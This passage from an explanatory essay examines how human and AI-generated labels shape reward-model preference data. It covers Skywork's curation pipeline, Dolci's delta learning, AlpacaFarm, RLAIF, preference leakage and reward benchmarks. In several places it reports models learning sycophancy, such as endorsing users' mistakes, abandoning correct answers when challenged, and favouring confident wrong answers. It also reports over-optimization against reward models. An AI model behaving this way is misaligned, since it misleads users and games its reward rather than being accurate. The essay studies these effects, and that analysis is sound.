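2. For gold pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, a search finds similar pairs in the unverified pool.
3. Several judge models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each judge answers repeatedly, and the developers combine its answers with those of the other judges.
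4. People label more pairs, which join the gold set.

The search in step 2 fetches up to eight new pairs if the reward model prefers the wrong answer. If it prefers the right one with probability p, the limit is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A 60% probability for the right dough answer would trigger a search for up to four similar pairs, and a 95% probability would trigger a search for one. This concentrates the judges' work on the reward model's weak spots, but only those the gold set reveals. If the gold set had no pairs on home canning, a mistake on that topic would not trigger a search.

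The paper gives no exact number of human labels. It reports that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the final 26 million pairs. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, a little less than Lambert's estimate, although some annotators were authors who worked without pay.

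### What counts as a human label

Annotators followed the written guideline for each pair rather than simply choosing the answer they liked better. They could consult search engines and language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program. On many objective pairs, a model had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. Annotators were not allowed to rely entirely on a language model and remained responsible for the decision.

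These aids make sense for checking a proof or a historical date. But they also let the opinions of language models into the labels that were supposed to correct them. The developers measured how often other ways of labelling reproduced the gold labels:

| Way of labelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
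| Judge models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The developers conclude that guided judges do better than people working alone. However, people with access to language models produced the gold labels, so the comparison favours methods that use the same tools. The similar gold pairs in the prompt may also have given away some answers. On subjective pairs, unaided people disagreed with the gold label 24% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people could explain most of that, but so could a guideline that required annotators to value something other people don't.

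The gold set also leaves out many difficult choices. Annotators prioritized pairs that a model had classified as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The developers acknowledge that following fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

### Filtering without people

The second stage processed the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without human labelling. In one filter, the best reward model from the first stage checked the original labels. If it gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance, the pair stayed. Otherwise, the judge models decided, again with similar gold pairs in their prompt.

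For the other filter, the developers trained a second reward model, the "gold" model, only on the human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

These two models are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The gold reward model learned directly from the gold set, and the other learned from judges that had seen gold examples. A bias in the annotators' guidelines could therefore pass both checks on millions of pairs.

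### Which parts made the difference

The developers measured each component by the reward model's average accuracy on a set of public benchmarks, most of which have labels that people did not supply directly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2* that progress in evaluating reward models has not always made them more useful for training. The figures below are therefore best used to compare versions of the pipeline.

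In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above the seed model's. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

In the first round, filtering new pairs with judge models alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the judges' prompt added 0.9 points over plain judge labels, so a modest number of human decisions can improve many model labels without anyone reading the new pairs.

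A separate test, also limited to the first round, compared three methods of human labelling. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. Labels from people who also saw the written description of each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and labels from people who followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Each group labelled a different set of pairs, and the sets had given scores up to 0.6 points apart before the test, so the gain from unaided labelling may be zero.

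These results show that people with good tools and instructions are valuable. Unaided human choices barely improved the reward model, perhaps because they contained more mistakes, or because factual checking raises benchmark scores more than matching people's tastes does. The developers, like many who summarise the results, say more broadly that human curation is crucial.

The developers considered it infeasible to remove components from the full pipeline, since each round depends on the one before. They did run one longer comparison, in which a reward model and judges filtered the same pairs for eight rounds without human guidance:

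| Stage | Original labels | Human-guided filter | Human-guided filter, with flipped pairs | Models alone | Models alone, with flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points after eight rounds, or 8.5 with the flipped pairs. The true gain may be larger, because the run without guidance reused pairs that the main run had collected, partly by searching for errors on human-verified data. Scores still rose by about three points without human guidance, so the models could improve the data a little on their own, but most of the improvement came from the guidance.

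The judges also changed during the project. Early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the final stage added stronger ones, some with web search. All the labelling models combined into a single judge scored 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 85.8 of the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The reward model did better on most benchmarks with subjective choices, and the judges did better on correctness. Much of the final quality may therefore come from strong judges, and the 0.1-point result is little evidence of what newer judges could achieve alone.

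### Flipping the discarded pairs

The filters discarded about 14 million pairs. For an experimental model, the developers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in discarded pairs and added them to the 26 million pairs. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Flipping a pair's label requires more trust in the filter than discarding the pair. A doubtful label is reason enough to discard a pair, but flipping is right only if the other answer is better. Suppose a filter rejects 100 pairs, of which 60 have the wrong label and 40 have two equally good answers. Discarding all 100 does little harm. Flipping them corrects 60 labels but also adds 40 false preferences, and if the filter tends to favour long answers, those 40 will favour length too.

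The eight-round comparison supports this argument. Flipped pairs added four points by the last round with the human-guided filter. With models alone, they added 0.3 points in the last round and lowered the score in most earlier rounds.

The developers also had people check samples of kept and flipped pairs. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When two older Skywork reward models did the filtering together, people agreed with 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the human-labelled data improved the filter, but the paper reports no sample size, and its limitations section still describes the flipped pool as lacking rigorous verification.

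If the two percentages held for all 40 million pairs, the original labels would have matched people's choices only 59% of the time. Public datasets could be that inaccurate, which would explain why adding more of them helped so little. But the samples may also have been unrepresentative, or the people checking them may have followed the same guidelines as the gold annotators and so tended to agree with the filter.

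Even if the flipped labels are accurate, the jump to 88.6 doesn't isolate the effect of flipping, because the experimental model trained on up to 14 million more pairs than the other model. A comparison with the same number of extra pairs that had passed the filter would have shown how much of the gain came from the additional data.

### Outside tests of the finished models

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the team behind the RewardBench benchmark had earlier warned Skywork's developers that about 5,000 prompts in their 80,000-pair dataset might overlap with the test. The developers removed the affected pairs, retrained their models and got higher scores, so the overlap had apparently not inflated the results. The cleaned dataset became the seed set for the larger pipeline, which also removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with a benchmark prompt. Such a filter can miss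 paraphrases.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of the newer Skywork models and two other reward models for biases. They used questions with known answers, so bad choices could not be explained as differences in taste.

In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The three Skywork models then scored agreement with the user higher 24%, 31% and 43% of the time, compared with 58% and 63% for the other two models. A language model trained to score well with any of the Skywork models could still learn to endorse users' mistakes.

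Accuracy also fell, by 22.6% on average across the five models, when Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one. On school maths problems, several of the newer models reversed the usual length bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for long answers went too far.

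They also found that rewards depended slightly on how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. When nearly all pairs in a dataset contain model-written text, the reward model may learn to recognise a familiar style as well as a good answer.

The study can't show that Skywork's curation caused these biases. The three models went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and the agreement bias varied widely between them. The study does show that, despite high benchmark scores and a human-guided filter, the models had biases that a preference for correct answers should have ruled out.

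### UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and Dolci

Other large public datasets involve people much less. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from other models, so the pairs include none of a newly trained model's own (on-policy) answers. If that model tends to leave out the yeast test, for example, the dataset may have no pair showing this mistake.

Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, addressed this by adding answers from the model in training (on-policy answers) to those from the pool and having a GPT judge compare them. If the model's own answer wins, training makes it more likely, and if it loses, training moves the model away from a mistake it actually makes. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published data do not specify which model wrote each answer. Outsiders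 therefore can't count the on-policy answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the institute's later family of models, describes a simpler way of producing pairs. For Dolci Think, the preference data for its reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, and both wrote out their reasoning first. The developers call this method delta learning because the model being trained learns from the difference between the two answers.

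The Olmo 3 team paired answers from Qwen3 32B with much weaker ones, partly because few open models showed their reasoning, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool. Training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the Qwen3 32B answers had also made it worse. The same answers were useful in the pairs because the model could learn from the differences between the better and worse answers instead of having to copy the better one.

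The datasets differ as follows:

| Dataset | How it labels pairs | Who wrote the answers | On-policy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings | A pool of other models | None for a new model |
| Tülu 3 | GPT judge | A pool and the model in training | Some, number unknown |
| Dolci Think | By construction | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None |
| Dolci Instruct, constructed pairs | By construction | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None |
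| Dolci Instruct, judged pairs | GPT-4.1 | 23 open models | Depends on the pool |

Dolci Instruct, the version for models that answer without lengthy reasoning, contains 125,000 pairs of each of the two kinds in the table and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* reports that the constructed and judged pairs complement each other.

In Dolci Think, people contribute mainly through the prompts and the choice of the final model. About 41,000 of the 200,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The developers filtered the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other AI companies, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because even an incorrect one might be a useful contrast. They then compared training runs on benchmarks and asked each candidate model questions to get a general impression of its behaviour. This could reveal an obvious fault,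 but it does not check whether people would agree with the labels.

### What a strong and a weak model transfer

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels has a simple form. Blank and colleagues write it as:

r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

Here p_C(y) is the probability that the chosen model, which is the stronger one, would write answer y, and p_R(y) is the same probability for the rejected model. An answer that the chosen model is ten times as likely to write as the rejected model gets a reward of 2.3, whatever the reason. The answer may be more accurate, or it may just contain a phrase that the chosen model uses more often.

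Blank and colleagues tested this with sycophantic agreement, which they define as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it with messages such as "That's wrong!" Olmo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on the constructed pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

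The likely source is a difference between the two Qwen models. Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO transfers this difference to the trained model along with the difference in ability. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem, and a label audit would probably have missed it too. Only 11 of the 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none of them showed the model giving up a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

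The judged pairs caused less than half the increase of the full dataset. Tülu 3's original preference training even lowered sycophantic agreement slightly. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. This comparison shows that the answers made the difference, but not which feature of the original data helped: the judge, the varied pool of models or the on-policy answers. Blank and colleagues think that very sycophantic models are less likely to produce nearly all the chosen answers when the pool is varied.

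Other evidence suggests that pairs from a single strong and weak model can also improve abilities less. *Olmo 3*'s predecessor, OLMo 2, used judged pairs from a pool of models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared that data with answers from several single pairs of models, including the two used for Dolci. The figures are average gains in percentage points over seven benchmarks:

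| Training data | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 preference data | 3.18 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The OLMo 2 data did much better, even though its developers hadn't designed it for either of the trained models. Much of its lead came from a test of following precise instructions, where it added 9 and 12 points. The trained models were small and the benchmarks measure ability, so the results don't contradict the gains that *Olmo 3* reports for its much larger reasoning models. But the results suggest that a wide gap between two models is not enough to make good preference data.

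### Datasets with human labels

HelpSteer3, released by Nvidia, is a useful contrast because people labelled its pairs. The Skywork developers trained a reward model on each of the popular public datasets and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. One of these uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models:

| Training data | Source of labels | Average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes |
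|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B mix | Model judge | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B mix | GPT judge | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | People | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| All public datasets combined | Mixed | 68.9 | 65.5 |

On the average score, HelpSteer3 comes within 0.6 points of UltraFeedback but beats the earlier HelpSteer2 by 4.6. The gap between the two HelpSteer datasets, both labelled by people, is therefore larger than the gap between HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size, so the comparison can't show whether human labels are better.

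The Chatbot Arena votes rank near the bottom on average score but lead clearly in the last column. Part of that lead arises because the training and test votes come from the same website and probably from similar users. Still, a developer who looked only at the average would have discarded the dataset that best predicted those users' choices.

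## Tests of the trained models with human evaluators and benchmarks

A reward model that predicts Chatbot Arena votes well is useful only if the language model trained with it writes answers that people like. The most direct test of augmentation is to train one model with the augmented pairs and another without them, then have people compare their answers blind. This test can reveal over-optimization, which label audits and held-out pairs miss.

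Most papers use a judge model instead of human evaluators, mainly because it is cheaper. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's answers with a baseline's on 805 prompts. Their language-model evaluators cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, so the same test would cost about $10. Testing fifty versions of a model would cost about $12,000 with people and $500 with the judge. Lambert points out that developers also got cheap evaluation from the infrastructure they built for cheap preference labels.

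### When the labeller and the evaluator share a taste

Suppose a judge model with a taste for length labels the augmented pairs, and a judge with the same taste compares the finished model with one trained on human labels alone. On 500 of 1,000 test prompts, the two answers are about equally long, and both the judge and people split evenly. On the other 500, the augmented model's answer is padded. The judge picks the padded answer 70% of the time and people pick it 45% of the time:

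| Evaluator | Wins when lengths are similar | Wins when its answer is padded | Win rate of the augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 250 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 60% |
| People | 250 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 47.5% |

The developer would report a clear improvement, although people slightly prefer the other model. Correcting for length would bring the judge's figure back to about 50%, but the developer would also have to correct separately for headings and for every other preference that the labeller and the evaluator share.

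### AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm lets researchers test training methods with simulated annotators before paying for real ones. Dubois and colleagues simulated a pool of 13 annotators by prompting several language models in different ways. For the training labels, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

They started from LLaMA 7B, which they had first trained to imitate 10,000 example answers. This model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 prompts, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators labelled them. Each set of labels produced a reward model, which then served as the target for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the resulting answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

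| Labels used for training | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% | 37% |
| Simulated annotators, with flips | 43% | 47% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% | |
| People | 55% | |

Training on simulated labels produced a gain of ten points when simulated annotators judged the model, but human evaluators found no gain in what appears to be the same model.

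Labels from GPT-4 alone did better, giving about half the gain of human labels. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of almost two points, so the five-point gap between GPT-4 and human labels could be partly chance. It could also partly reflect shared preferences, because the 16 crowdworkers who labelled the training pairs apparently came from the same pool as the evaluators. Dubois and colleagues had chosen these workers from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers' own choices. The workers liked long answers, and PPO more than doubled the average length.

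The paper's best-known result is a rank correlation of 0.98, across eleven models, between results with simulated labels and evaluators and results with human labels and evaluators. A method that does well in the first setting therefore tends to do well in the second. This doesn't establish that people like models trained on simulated labels, and the table suggests that they may not.

Dubois and colleagues also varied how hard they optimized against the reward model. With human labels and human evaluators, the win rate rose and then fell, as is usual with over-optimization. When GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the outputs, the win rate did not fall. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's consistency, since noisier labels make a worse reward model. But an evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the labeller would also hide the fall. In either case, a developer who relied on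 GPT-4 would have kept optimizing for too long.

### RLAIF vs. RLHF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) obtained a more favourable result for AI labels, which they used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They had a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, relabel existing human-labelled pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller model. The amount of data was the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the labels' source.

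People ranked the answers without ties. In all, the experiments used about 2,000 sets of answers with three raters each. Because both kinds of training made answers longer, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
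| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the uncorrected columns is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of label are equal. If a comparison used 500 prompts, for example, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about three or four points. The length correction matters more because it removes over half of both models' lead on summaries, which shows that length affects human evaluation too.

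On a third task, avoiding harmful answers, human evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. They judged only whether each answer was harmless, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

A less prominent experiment is closer to augmentation, because it added AI labels to human ones instead of replacing them. On summaries, the model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone. After correcting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on both kinds of label 48% of the time. The differences without the length correction weren't significant, so the AI labels may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Lee and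 colleagues suggest that far more AI labels, or human labels collected later on the improved model's answers, might have given a better result.

The study also shows that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how much people will like the language model trained with it. On held-out human choices between summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. People still liked the resulting language models about equally. Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of AI labels made with different prompts. The reward models trained on them were 77.9% and 74.2% accurate, and people preferred the language model trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time (55% at equal length).

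### What carries over to newer models

The sizes of these effects would probably be different today. Current judge models are far stronger than PaLM 2 or the original GPT-4, and Lee and colleagues found that stronger labellers agreed with people more often (78% for PaLM 2 L, 63% for the smallest version). Better labels might close the gap that AlpacaFarm found. However, the labeller in both main comparisons was much more capable than the model being trained, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a developer of the most advanced models has no such labeller. Both studies also used short, simple tasks, on which people can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Long research reports and agents' work are harder to compare, for both people and models.

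The danger of using similar models to label and evaluate doesn't depend on the models' strength in the same way. A stronger judge may make fewer mistakes and still rate headings higher than people do, as some judges in the earlier audits did.

Two more recent human evaluations are less direct. In Ding and colleagues (2026), raters compared trained models on behalf of invented personas. The human evaluation in an appendix to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests the reward models, not language models trained with them. On a private set of human-labelled pairs, the best Skywork reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3% and the smallest of the three Skywork models tested 71.0%. The test omits the older Skywork reward models, so it can't show how much the new data improved agreement.

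The same appendix of *Skywork-Reward-V2* tests trained language models on benchmarks scored by judge models. Reinforcement learning with the best new reward model raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.2 to 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the better of two older reward models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose from 40.0 to 52.3, compared with 49.0. Language models also labelled most of the training pairs, so these sizeable gains may partly reflect preferences that the labellers and judges share.

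### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

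The preference leakage score compares two student models and the two judges related to them. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above that student's average, the score is 20%. When the students are about equally good, the score is roughly how many percentage points a win rate changes when the developer switches judges.

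With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended strongly on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers (different prompts) | 22.3% |
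| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most troubling in practice. The judge's preferences passed to one model, then to another trained on the first model's answers, and weakened little. A developer who trains on public data may not know which models were used to train the models that generated it.

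For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both students that Li and colleagues tested. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges have the same preferences, in which case switching from one to the other would give false reassurance. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it can't distinguish these cases or show which judge agrees more with people.

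These figures are for students trained to imitate whole answers. Li and colleagues also ran a DPO test in which the large models only chose between two existing answers, and the score fell to 5.2%. They attribute the drop to the training method, but it seems at least as likely that the score fell because the student never saw text written by the judge. If so, datasets in which a model only labels other models' answers should leak much less than datasets whose chosen answers come from the judge or a related model. A DPO test on answer pairs that the related model both wrote and labeled would have distinguished the two explanations.

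Leakage increased with the share of the related model's text in the training data, with no apparent safe threshold, and was greater in smaller students. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had therefore learned recognisable patterns, which the judges apparently rewarded without identifying their source.

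Rewriting the answers before judging removes some of those habits. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, neutralising the style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Rewriting can also remove style and formatting that people may care about.

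Li and colleagues tested other remedies against human verdicts. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student over the other model, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy. Asking the judge to reason first reduced it to 15.6, while changing the prompt and paraphrasing the answers increased it slightly. The best method, contextual calibration, reduced it to 7.3 by measuring the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting its scores to correct for it. Choosing an unrelated judge is simpler, but for the reason above the developer should still check it against some human verdicts.

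### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models are cheaper still, because they don't require training a language model. Each is a fixed set of prompts with answers, and the score is usually the share of prompts on which the reward model gives the better answer the highest score. What this says about human preference depends on who or what decided which answer is better:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels |
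|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena on 16,038 pairs |
| PPE Correctness | Programs and known solutions for mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instructions |
| RewardBench | Hand-checked choices, working code against faulty code, and requests a model should or shouldn't refuse |
| RewardBench 2 | Language models, programs and manual checks, plus off-topic answers made by construction |

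The first two come from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). PPE Preference comes closest to measuring what people want, but each label is a single person's vote, so a score well below 100% may be close to the best possible. The votes also come only from people who chose to visit one website.

PPE Correctness avoids this noise and does not measure taste. It has 32 answers by the same model for each of 2,555 prompts, so it can test how well a reward model chooses as the number of answers grows. On a set of programming problems, many reward models began to pick worse answers as that number grew, which accuracy on fixed pairs would not have shown.

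*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, became the standard one. Its pairs cover chat, reasoning and safety. Frick and colleagues object to rejected answers made by altering a good answer, because real models make different mistakes. A reward model can do well on such pairs by detecting traces of the alteration, and it may have learned to do this if its training pairs were labelled according to how the answers were made.

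To test whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how well the language models trained with them perform, Frick and colleagues trained versions of one language model with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on their responses. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in the votes.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares RewardBench scores for 31 leading open reward models with their average scores on seven newer tests. The two rose together over the whole range, but among models scoring from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, a higher score could come with a higher, lower or unchanged average on the other tests. For example, an older Skywork model scored 93.1 on RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o, but it matched 62.2% of the votes in PPE Preference, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

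Part of the explanation may be that the leading models were so similar. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data, so their small differences in score may have come from fitting the benchmark. A gain of two or three points on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that augmentation improved a model already near the top.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues made the successor harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. The topics now include factual accuracy and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four instead of two.

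Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The format alone could account for much of that drop, because a reward model must score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that is right in 90% of pairwise comparisons would do this only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

Another category has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, training could push a language model to always give the same answer, such as "red".

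Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate well with a reward model's ability to pick good answers from a sample. They predict the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, where results can also be much worse if the reward model and the language model being trained come from different lines of models. Developers therefore can't choose a reward model by its score alone.

Malik and colleagues chose to test correctness because they consider human preferences subjective. For factual questions, two language models judge which answers are accurate, and an answer counts only if they agree. In the category on staying on topic, a model produces the bad answers by responding to a slightly altered prompt, and the researchers checked this method rather than every item. These methods are sensible for measuring skill, but a developer who wants to know whether augmented data preserved the preferences in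 a seed set needs held-out human choices of the same kind as those in the seed set.

### A test that would settle the question

Suppose a developer has 2,000 human-labelled pairs and adds 8,000 augmented ones. A convincing test would start from the same language model and train three versions:

1. One learns from the 2,000 human-labelled pairs alone.
2. One learns from all 10,000 pairs, including the augmented ones.
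3. One learns from 10,000 human-labelled pairs, ideally with the same prompts and answers as the second version.

If people prefer the second version to the first, augmentation helped. Comparing the second version with the third, which uses the same amount of data, shows what the developer lost by not asking people. Without the third version, the developer couldn't rule out that a gain came only from having more data. If a strong model wrote the new answers, a fourth version trained only to imitate them would show whether the gain came from preferences at all. The developer should also repeat each training run a few times, since two runs on the same data can produce models of different quality.

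The evaluators should see the answers in random order, without knowing which version produced them, and should not be the people who labelled the training pairs. Reliably detecting a preference of 53% to 47% takes about 2,200 prompts, which would cost about $650 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid, about $0.30 per comparison. The 8,000 extra human labels for the third version would cost much more, $8,000 or above at Lambert's estimate.

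As in a label audit, a problem with a rare topic can have little effect on the overall figure, so the developer should also test sensitive topics separately. About 200 prompts per topic are enough to detect a 60% to 40% preference.

An overall win rate can also hide differences between groups of evaluators. Suppose 70% of evaluators choose the augmented model's answers 54% of the time, and the other 30% choose them only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 49.8%, which looks like a tie, although the smaller group clearly prefers the model without augmentation. The developer can detect a split by language or expertise, for example, only by recording those details and recruiting enough evaluators from each group.
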